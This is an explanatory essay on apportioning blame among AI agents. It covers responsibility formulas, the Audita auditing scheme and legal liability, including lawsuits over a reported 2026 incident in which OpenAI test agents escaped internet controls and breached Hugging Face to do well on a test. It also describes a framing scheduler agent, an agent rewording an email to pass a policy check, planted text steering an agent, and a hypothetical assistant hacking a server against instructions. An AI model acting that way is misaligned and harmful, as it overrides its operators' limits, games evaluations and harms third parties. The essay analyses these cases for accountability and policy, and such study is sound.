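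Much of this system was still unfinished in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* records that the government consulted on the detailed regulations from December 2025 to March 2026. The part of the 2024 Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. In late July, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported that much of the rest still depended on secondary legislation, and a September summary by Carrilho (2026) gives 2027 as the target for full implementation. Britain can therefore license a robotaxi service before it has finished the rules on who is responsible for how the cars drive.

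## Calculating each agent's share of blame for a joint failure

Under the rules for driverless cars, an investigator can check separately whether each car responded as it should have. This does little to divide the blame when several agents in a team made mistakes and correcting any one mistake would not have changed the outcome. Researchers have proposed formulas for such cases, some for how much each agent contributed and others for how much blame it deserves.

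Chockler and Halpern's 2004 formula sets an agent's degree of responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this agent alone. The first section used this formula to give each car a degree of 1/2. Suppose a committee of eleven approves a harmful plan by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six could have stopped it by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote was 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch before one member's vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each member has a degree of 1/6.

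These degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one, instead of 1, so they can't be used as shares to divide damages. As with the two cars, they also ignore what each agent knew.

### What the agent believed and what it could afford to do

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure in 2018 that takes account of beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give it in a slightly simpler form:

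blameworthiness = (p − p′) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome given what the agent did, and p′ is its probability under some alternative, both according to the agent's beliefs. The extra cost is how much more effort, time or danger the alternative would have involved. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and choosing a larger N makes cost count for less. If the agent had several alternatives, its score is the highest that any of them gives.

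Suppose a mechanic skips a lift inspection, believing this raises the chance of a breakdown from 5% to 30%. If the inspection would have cost him 20 and N is 100, his blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. If the inspection would have endangered his life, at a cost of 95, his blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.01.

An investigator can also calculate blame from the beliefs the agent should have had. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is fit to drive, but this doesn't excuse him. This approach seems especially useful for programs, whose beliefs are hard to establish. The investigator could use the probabilities a competent developer would have assigned.

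The measure works badly for groups because it runs into the problem of many hands. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do, and the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero because he correctly believed that his own catch would make no difference.

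Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first. They compare what happened with what the group could have achieved together, and lower the score to account for the cost of coordinating. Suppose that sensors to monitor each catch would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 99% to 9%, at an extra cost of a quarter of N. The group's score is then 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordination might have cost nearly N, and the score would be close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that it may be impossible to fully model how a group might coordinate, so they use estimated costs as inputs, and the score depends heavily on those estimates.

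They then divide the group's score among its members with the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds to the score across every order in which the members could join. If the fishermen are interchangeable, each gets less than 0.007. That might be a fair share of the bill for restocking the lake, but it seems too low as a measure of guilt. Two people who push a car onto a railway line together are not each half as guilty as someone who does it alone. Dividing a fixed total makes sense for money, but it is less clear why blame should have a fixed total.

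### Three agents approve a false invoice

A formula for dividing a loss avoids that objection. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider a team with one shared goal. They use the word "blame" for each agent's part in the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it got:

Δ = J(π*) − J(π)

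J is the team's expected total reward, π is the set of policies the agents used, and π* is the best set they could have used. For any group S within the team, Δ_S is the reward S could have recovered by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs. The methods differ in how they turn these amounts into a score for each agent.

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote whether to pay an invoice. The invoice is false, but all three approve it, and their firm loses $1,000. Correcting any two agents would have prevented the loss, but correcting only one would not, since the other two would have outvoted it.

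Under the simplest method, marginal contribution, each agent's share of blame is the amount of the loss it could have prevented alone. In this case no agent could have prevented any of it alone, so each gets zero blame, even though any two of them together could have prevented the loss.

Calculating the Shapley value involves correcting the three agents one at a time. The first correction recovers nothing, the second recovers 1, and the third adds nothing. Each agent comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

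The Banzhaf index instead gives equal weight to every group of other agents that one might have corrected already. Each agent has four such groups: neither of the others, the first, the second, or both. Correcting the agent adds 1 in two of the four cases, so its score is 1/2. The three scores add up to 1.5, which is more than the firm lost.

| Method | Blame for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
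| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Average participation | 4/21 | 4/7 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed the last method themselves. Marginal contribution can also assign too much blame. If a single rejection had been enough to stop the payment, each agent could have saved the whole amount alone, so each would get a blame score of 1 and the total would be 3. In a small simulation with four agents, marginal contribution assigned too much blame when one agent could have fixed the problem, and the Banzhaf index did so when two agents were needed.

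The Shapley value looks best here because it is the only method that divides exactly the whole loss, blames agents with the same effect equally, and bases an agent's blame only on how much correcting that agent would improve the outcome, with a larger improvement never meaning less blame. Peyton Young proved the general result in 1985, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove it for their setting.

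### More blame for a better result

The Shapley value has a serious fault, however. An agent can improve the team's result and receive more blame for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this with two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team's reward is:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 | Second agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
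| First agent chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents choose 0 and earn nothing, 2 less than they could have. Either could have earned the full 2 for the team by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1. Then the first agent switches to 1, which raises the reward to 0.9 and cuts the loss to 1.1. But the second agent can no longer affect the result, so the first agent's share of the blame rises from half to all of it, even though the loss is smaller.

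If penalties follow blame, the first agent would do better to leave the team with nothing. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid blaming an agent more for an improvement while also dividing the whole loss, treating equal agents equally, and sparing agents who make no difference.

Their own method, average participation, leaves part of the loss unassigned. For each possible group of agents, it divides what the group could have recovered equally among its members, leaving out anyone whose correction never makes a difference. It then averages each agent's share over all the groups. The invoice example has seven groups. The three pairs and the full team could each have recovered 1, and the three single agents nothing, so the method assigns 4/7 of the loss in total and leaves 3/7 unassigned.

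In the two-agent example, average participation lowers the first agent's blame from 1 to about 0.73 when that agent improves the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that an improvement never raises an agent's blame as long as the same agents continue to matter. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the second agent stops mattering. If every 0.9 in the table were 0.1, the first agent's blame would rise from 1 to about 1.27 when it switched. Average participation therefore leaves some of the loss unassigned and doesn't fully remove the bad incentive. Marginal contribution does remove it, but assigns no blame for the false invoice.

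All these methods assign blame by results alone, and Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which that seems wrong. Two drivers collide at an intersection, both below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash, while the other would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged by results, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. Under a rule-based account, the driver who ran the stop sign would be to blame, which is surely the better verdict. Triantafyllou and colleagues present their approach as a complement to rules, and it probably works best that way.

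### Less blame when the evidence is unclear

Investigators often don't know exactly what each agent did. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To apply it, investigators calculate an agent's blame under every version of events that fits the evidence and use the lowest figure.

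Suppose the log shows that the first two agents approved the false invoice but not how the third voted. If the third approved it, the Shapley value gives each agent 1/3. If the third voted against it, either of the other two could have stopped the payment alone, so they get 1/2 each and the third gets 0. The rule therefore gives each agent the smaller of its two possible shares, which is 1/3 for each of the first two and 0 for the third. This leaves a third of the loss unassigned.

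The guarantee has been proven, but it holds only if the agents' true policies are among those considered. In simulations, an investigator who used a best estimate of the policies typically blamed some agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The cautious rule never blamed an agent too much, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. It can also encourage bad record-keeping, because if the firm that supplied the third agent also keeps the log, the firm benefits from losing the entry.

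### When the agents have different goals

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have no best joint result to compare with the actual one, because the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. One alternative is to specify a bad outcome and divide responsibility for it between the agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does this for systems in which chance also affects the outcome.

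In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction from different directions. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance. They crash unless at least one stops. Neither car brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, so the cars can be responsible for at most the remaining 0.88.

To divide the blame, Mu and Najib keep some agents' actions as they were and assume that the rest did everything possible to prevent the crash. If car 1 fails to brake but car 2 brakes, the chance of a crash is 0.6. If car 1 brakes but car 2 fails to, it is 0.2. Car 1's failure therefore raises the chance by 0.48 (from 0.12 to 0.6) if it is counted before car 2's, and by 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1) if it is counted after. Car 1's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.64. Car 2's, calculated the same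 way, is 0.24.

Car 1 gets more responsibility because its brakes could have done more good. This is reasonable as long as nobody chooses the brakes with the formula in mind. If car 1 had brakes as bad as car 2's, its responsibility for the same crash would be only 0.32. A maker could halve its share by fitting worse brakes, so the formula would have to be combined with a separate duty to fit decent ones.

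The method also works for the two sellers in the ten-dollar market, whose customers always paid at least 5 dollars. If the bad outcome is a price above 2 dollars, either seller could have prevented it alone, so each gets half the blame. But someone has to decide that a price above 2 dollars is bad, and the sellers would disagree. The calculation can show who made a difference to a chosen outcome, but not which outcomes agents have a duty to prevent.

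Mu and Najib then suppose that agents care about their own responsibility. Each agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. Their formula gives these degrees for the two cars:

| What the cars do | Chance of a crash | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
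| Only car 1 brakes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only car 2 brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both brake | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that not braking saves each car time worth 3, that λ is 10, and that the cars ignore damage to themselves. Car 1 would lose at least 4.8 by not braking, which is more than the 3 it would save, so it brakes. Once car 1 brakes, car 2 would lose only 0.8 by not braking, so it drives on. Car 2 will brake only if λ is above 37.5. If λ equals the harm that a crash does, car 2's loss equals the expected harm from the extra risk it adds, which is what an economist would want.

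Mu and Najib prove several properties of their formula and describe a way to compute stable sets of policies, but they report no experiments. Nobody has shown that real driving programs would learn such behaviour, or how a regulator would make a firm's agents factor λ into their decisions. The calculation may also be too slow for large systems, because the Shapley value requires a figure for every possible group of agents, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

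### Framing an agent that followed the rules

If blame has consequences, some agents will try to shift it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, show that a dishonest agent can make an innocent one a genuine cause of harm. Suppose a stock-keeping program in a warehouse posts an honest report every morning, and a malicious scheduling program secretly checks for it. If the report is there, the scheduling program sends a forklift into the aisle where people are working and cites the report as the reason. If the report is missing, it behaves normally. The accident would not have happened without the report, so the stock-keeping program's degree of responsibility is 1, and an honest reconstruction would confirm it.

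A second trick is to arrange things so that harm is about to happen anyway and only the victim can still prevent it. The dishonest agent's action then need not be a cause of the harm.

Audita is an auditing system that separates causal involvement from culpability. Agents sign every message and list the earlier messages they acted on, and the system seals the record so that later changes can be detected. Each agent also has registered duties, such as combining its inputs by a stated rule. The system finds an agent culpable only if the agent helped cause the harm and breached a duty, either through its own signed messages or by failing to send a required one. The stock-keeping program breached no duty, so it is involved but not culpable.

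Du and Chen prove that if an agent kept its duties, no coalition can make it culpable. They also prove that if a coalition has raised an innocent agent's responsibility by departing from declared standard behaviour, rerunning the events can identify a set of departures that produced the increase. A rerun would expose the scheduling program's secret rule, because the stock-keeping program's responsibility would disappear if the scheduler behaved normally.

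The proofs assume that an auditor can rerun the agents exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. If the agents use a commercial model that the auditor can't rerun exactly, the check becomes statistical. The assumption about recorded messages is probably the easiest to break. Two dishonest agents could coordinate through a private channel, or one could park a forklift where another will have to swerve around it.

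The protection also has a drawback. Du and Chen prove that when agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on duties and the record can both clear everyone who complied and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Culpability also depends heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A developer could therefore try to limit its blame by having few duties registered before an accident, even if it can't shift blame afterward.

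### Finding the agent and the step

Developers trace failures for a more practical reason, which is to learn what to fix. Most automated methods give a language model the log of a failed task and have it identify the agent at fault and the step where the error occurred. The Who&When benchmark, from 2025, tests this on 184 logs of failed teams. According to Du and Chen, the best such methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

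However, the benchmark attributes each failure to a single agent. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its logs, an agent whose job was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label blames a different agent. If a programmer writes a bug and a reviewer approves it without reading it, it is hard to say that only one of them is at fault.

Du and Chen ran their own tests on a team of agents that solved school maths problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers each produced an answer, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen deliberately introduced some of the faults. Of the 145 failures caused by a single fault, 138 involved both a solver and the aggregator, which had a duty that would have prevented the failure if fulfilled.

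They then measured how far each method's scores were from the true degrees of responsibility:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Correct one step at a time and see whether the failure disappears | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

Audita had a built-in advantage because the "true" degrees follow Du and Chen's own account of duty and causation, which Audita was designed to compute. The Shapley value came fairly close even though it takes no account of duties, and it had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the team ran on the smallest model. The language models were open ones from 2024, so the first row is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

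These judges sometimes blamed innocent agents, a failure that seems worth checking for in newer models. In simulated robot accidents for which nobody was to blame, they named a culprit in every run, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". In another simulation, a robot hit a maintenance worker because nobody had issued the required order to halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that had stayed silent. Investigators can easily miss such an agent if they draw up their list of suspects from the actions agents took.

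### What the records have to contain

No method of assigning blame can recover what nobody recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and emails somebody information it should have kept private. The log might show that the agent queried a database and sent an email, but not what it asked for or what came back. It might also omit that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without these entries, an investigator can't tell whether the person approved the email carelessly or the agent reworded it to get past the check.

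A useful log therefore includes each action with its inputs and results, failed attempts, retries, approvals, and who delegated the task to whom. If agent A passes a job to agent B, which uses another company's tool, a log of B's actions alone will make B look like the source of the problem. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. For example, nobody can tell from a log with no approvals whether an agent had permission to make a payment.

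The investigator must also be able to trust the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so changing one breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders check the log without trusting the company that kept it. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

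An ordinary log shows only the order of events, so an investigator has to guess which earlier message led an agent to act. Audita's agents state this themselves, but they may lie, as the scheduling program did when it cited the stock report. Rerunning the events without the report would not expose the lie, because the secret rule did depend on the report. The investigator would also have to replace the scheduler's behaviour with normal behaviour, which is possible only if somebody recorded beforehand what normal behaviour was.

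Whoever keeps the log may have reason to destroy part of it, even if the law requires traceability. Audita deals with this by reporting responsibility as a range. Du and Chen prove that deleting evidence can lower the bottom of a guilty agent's range but can't bring the top below its original level. They also prove that the audit lists each missing message with its author. For the false invoice, the same approach would put the third agent's blame between 0 and 1/3. The cautious rule would still charge that agent's supplier nothing, but the supplier would have to explain what happened to the missing vote.

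## Legal liability when AI agents harm outsiders or one another

To recover money for an accident, the victim needs a legal claim against a person or a company, because an AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. An audit that divides the blame doesn't entitle her to compensation. She might sue the firm that used the agent, the firm that built it, or somebody who tampered with it. If one firm both built and used the agent, the dispute is mainly about what that firm knew and did. If agents from several firms worked together, she may not know which firms to sue.

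### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built and run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models and had reduced their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model did most of this.

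Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' actions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. In a later account, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, policy researcher Soham Mehta says they were trying to find out how the test was scoring them. In both accounts, the agents attacked the company to do well on a task that OpenAI had set.

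OpenAI nevertheless had chances to prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that alignment (getting a model to do what people want) had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report showed the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

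These warning signs matter a great deal in court, but the outside investigators couldn't say much about them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of the public evidence about May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The mistakes it admits are probably real, since a company has little reason to invent them, but there may be others.

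### The claims against OpenAI

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, and in September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) then sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

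LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. That law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked its computers. It is therefore suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, and asking for an order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems. Under that law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the violation, so the judge may dismiss the suit without deciding whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

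California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't have to show any loss of his own. He sued on 16 November under the same law and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants any profits from the alleged misconduct, up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct.

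The penalty would be $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $1.75 million if it instead counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. Neither sum would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders are probably the more important part of the case.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The reply is relevant because judges often consider industry practice when deciding how much care is reasonable, but it isn't a complete answer, since a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for storm losses because their boats had no working radios, although few tugboats carried radios at the time.

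Other officials are still investigating. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, has demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Florida is also suing OpenAI, but its complaint dates from 1 June, before the breach (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). By 17 November, no court had ruled on California's claims.

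### Did the company know?

California's computer crime law applies to someone who enters a system "knowingly and without permission" or causes others to. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that such laws are hard to apply to a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Missing a warning sign is evidence of carelessness, which falls short of the knowledge California's law requires.

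A court might try to treat the agents' information as the company's own, as courts often do with what an employee knows. The 2020 Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 shows one difficulty with this. A cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update its security credentials, and its program lost access to outside prices. Another firm's trading program then sold Ethereum on the exchange for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted the trades undone, arguing that the seller must have known they were a mistake. The court instead considered what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the program. He had known nothing about this mistake, so the court upheld the trades.

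That test works fairly well for a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer has the guilty knowledge only if they wrote instructions to exploit an obvious error. But no programmer wrote a rule that sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so the test would almost always clear the maker of a learned system. One judge in Quoine dissented and asked whether any reasonable trader, seeing the trades, would have recognised a gross error. His approach suits learned systems better, because any reasonable person watching 700 agents attack another company would have known that they had no permission. But it would make OpenAI liable for knowing something that perhaps none of its staff knew at the time, which is a very broad reading of "knowingly" in a criminal statute.

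### What California's AB 316 rules out

LASST relies on Assembly Bill 316, which deals with part of this problem. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), these defendants cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST argues that OpenAI is therefore responsible, as both developer and deployer.

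Even when the law removes a defence, someone who sues for hacking must still prove knowledge, and someone who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness. The defendant can also present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. Although OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted by themselves, it can still argue that nobody at the company knew about the attack or could have expected it, which will often have nearly the same effect.

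The wording of AB 316 is also a problem for LASST, because the law concerns harm to the plaintiff and LASST doesn't claim that the agents hacked it. Hugging Face could have used the law much more easily.

### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, and it was still only a bill when Dickinson Wright discussed it in November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

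| Party | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Developers could face both criminal charges and civil suits. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

Hawley argues that companies will train their agents more carefully if they know they will pay for the damage. He also objects to executives who say their products could get out of control but accept no responsibility for the results. The bill would have made a case like Hugging Face's easier. A developer that tests its models' cybersecurity abilities has reason to know that the models might be able to hack, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. However, OpenAI could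 not face criminal charges under the new Act for what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the event.

The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear how a program could do that. In a newspaper article, Hawley wrote about users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which is a more workable test because it depends on the user's choices. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered warned more generally against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something illegal. The bill partly addresses this concern by making unreasonable safeguards a condition of liability, though prison seems a severe penalty for merely having had reason to know.

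### An invitation sent by three agents

The bill would not help the victim of an ordinary mistake. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent from firm X to arrange interviews. X's agent hands the scheduling to an agent from firm Y, which writes an invitation that names the job, as most of its users want. It also calls an agent from firm Z to look up one candidate's email address. Z's agent returns her current address, which belongs to her employer. Her manager reads the invitation and dismisses her, and she loses $30,000 in pay before she finds other work.

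None of the agents malfunctioned. She would still have her job if X's agent had marked the search as confidential, if Y's had left out the job, or if Z's had looked for a private address. Each agent therefore made a difference, and blame formulas such as the Shapley value would assign each a third of the blame, although the recruiter had never heard of Y or Z.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. She observes that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence. Its wording seems to answer part of this. X, Y and Z each developed an AI system that allegedly caused the harm, so none of them could use its own AI's autonomy as a defence. But each could still blame another firm's agent, because AB 316 allows evidence of other people's fault. The woman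 might therefore defeat every autonomy defence and still not know who owes her the money.

### Making the deployer answer

The firm that deployed the agent is usually the easiest party for a victim to identify. That firm chose the task and benefits from it, so holding it liable seems fair, much as an employer pays when an employee injures someone on the job.

Supporters of this view often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot gave. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

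People often read too much into the case. Because the tribunal found that Air Canada itself hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it didn't need to decide whether a company is liable for a program's actions as it is for an employee's. Also, unlike Hugging Face and the dismissed woman, Moffatt was a customer who relied on the company's own website.

American agency law helps victims less than one might expect. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. As Dickinson Wright concludes, a company therefore can't argue that its AI agent acted on its own, as employers sometimes can about an employee. But the same rule can protect the company. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was careful, whereas someone who uses an instrument is generally liable only for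 her own carelessness or bad intentions, one of which the victim has to prove.

This rule would at least make the right company liable to Hugging Face, since OpenAI deployed the agents. It would make the recruiter liable to the woman. The recruiter could have told X's agent to keep the search confidential but had no way to supervise Y and Z. Srinivasan thinks the chain of authorisation breaks when agents choose one another. But agency law has long dealt with human agents who appoint helpers. If a principal lets an agent appoint a subagent, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Courts could apply this to the firms instead of the programs. X would then be responsible to the recruiter for its choice of Y, and Y to X for its choice of Z. The recruiter might pay the woman first and recover the money from X, unless its contract with X prevents this.

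### Making the developer answer

Firms higher up the chain can do more about an agent's behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley argues that AI agents are products, and that makers of faulty products pay for the harm they cause. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products for this purpose, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Some American courts are moving towards treating AI systems as products without the bill. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go ahead in Garcia v. Character Technologies.

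The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The maker can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence in some circumstances.

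The directive would have done little for either victim. Hugging Face could not have claimed, because the breach came before the directive's starting date and only individuals can claim. Individuals can claim for death, injury and some damage to property or data, but not for lost pay alone, so the woman would get nothing unless losing her job had caused a recognised psychological injury. These limits make sense for products like kettles, because a maker can estimate how many people a faulty kettle might burn. But much of the harm that software agents do is financial, and the directive doesn't cover it even when the agent is faulty.

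Combinations of agents are also difficult for American law. It has special rules for the maker of a component, but Srinivasan points out that they assume somebody selected fixed parts in advance. X never selected Y's agent, so it is unclear whether X assembled anything. The directive is more flexible because it requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it. X knew that its agent would delegate, so a court could find the agent defective for passing on a candidate's details without marking them confidential.

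In employment cases, an American plaintiff can sometimes sue the developer as the employer's agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer had turned him down. In 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had given it their traditional job of screening applicants. The court hasn't decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

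In Mobley v. Workday, "agent" means a company. That avoids the question of whether a program can be an agent, and it would suit X, Y and Z well. But the theory depends on discrimination laws that define an employer to include its agents. A candidate who loses her job because of a careless email has no such statute to rely on. OpenAI, for its part, was working only for itself when it tested its models.

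### When somebody has manipulated the agent

All of this changes if somebody deliberately caused the mistake. Suppose a rival recruiter planted text in a public directory that led Z's agent to return work addresses. The rival would deserve the blame, and few people would object to making it pay everything. The same judgement applies to the seller in the first section who tricked a shopping agent into revealing a card number.

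But a manipulator can be hard to find or may have no money. If the victim could sue only the manipulator, firms would also have less reason to protect their agents. Ordinary negligence law can hold both the manipulator and the firm liable when the attack was foreseeable and the firm failed to take reasonable precautions. The EU directive likewise doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party's act also contributed to the harm.

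This principle doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident. No one outside OpenAI is known to have steered the agents, so OpenAI can't shift responsibility to an outsider. The agents did influence one another, but OpenAI built and ran them all.

### Singapore's paper on carelessness and surprise

If nobody acted deliberately and no special statute applies, victims mostly have to rely on negligence claims. The most detailed official discussion of how such claims would work is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in May 2026. It came from a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases.

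Their main example resembles the Hugging Face breach, which happened two months later. A woman tells her personal assistant, a general-purpose agent, to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. She has told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. The document with her details is on a cloud company's server, which is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that she is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks the server. This causes more downtime and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people have their identities stolen.

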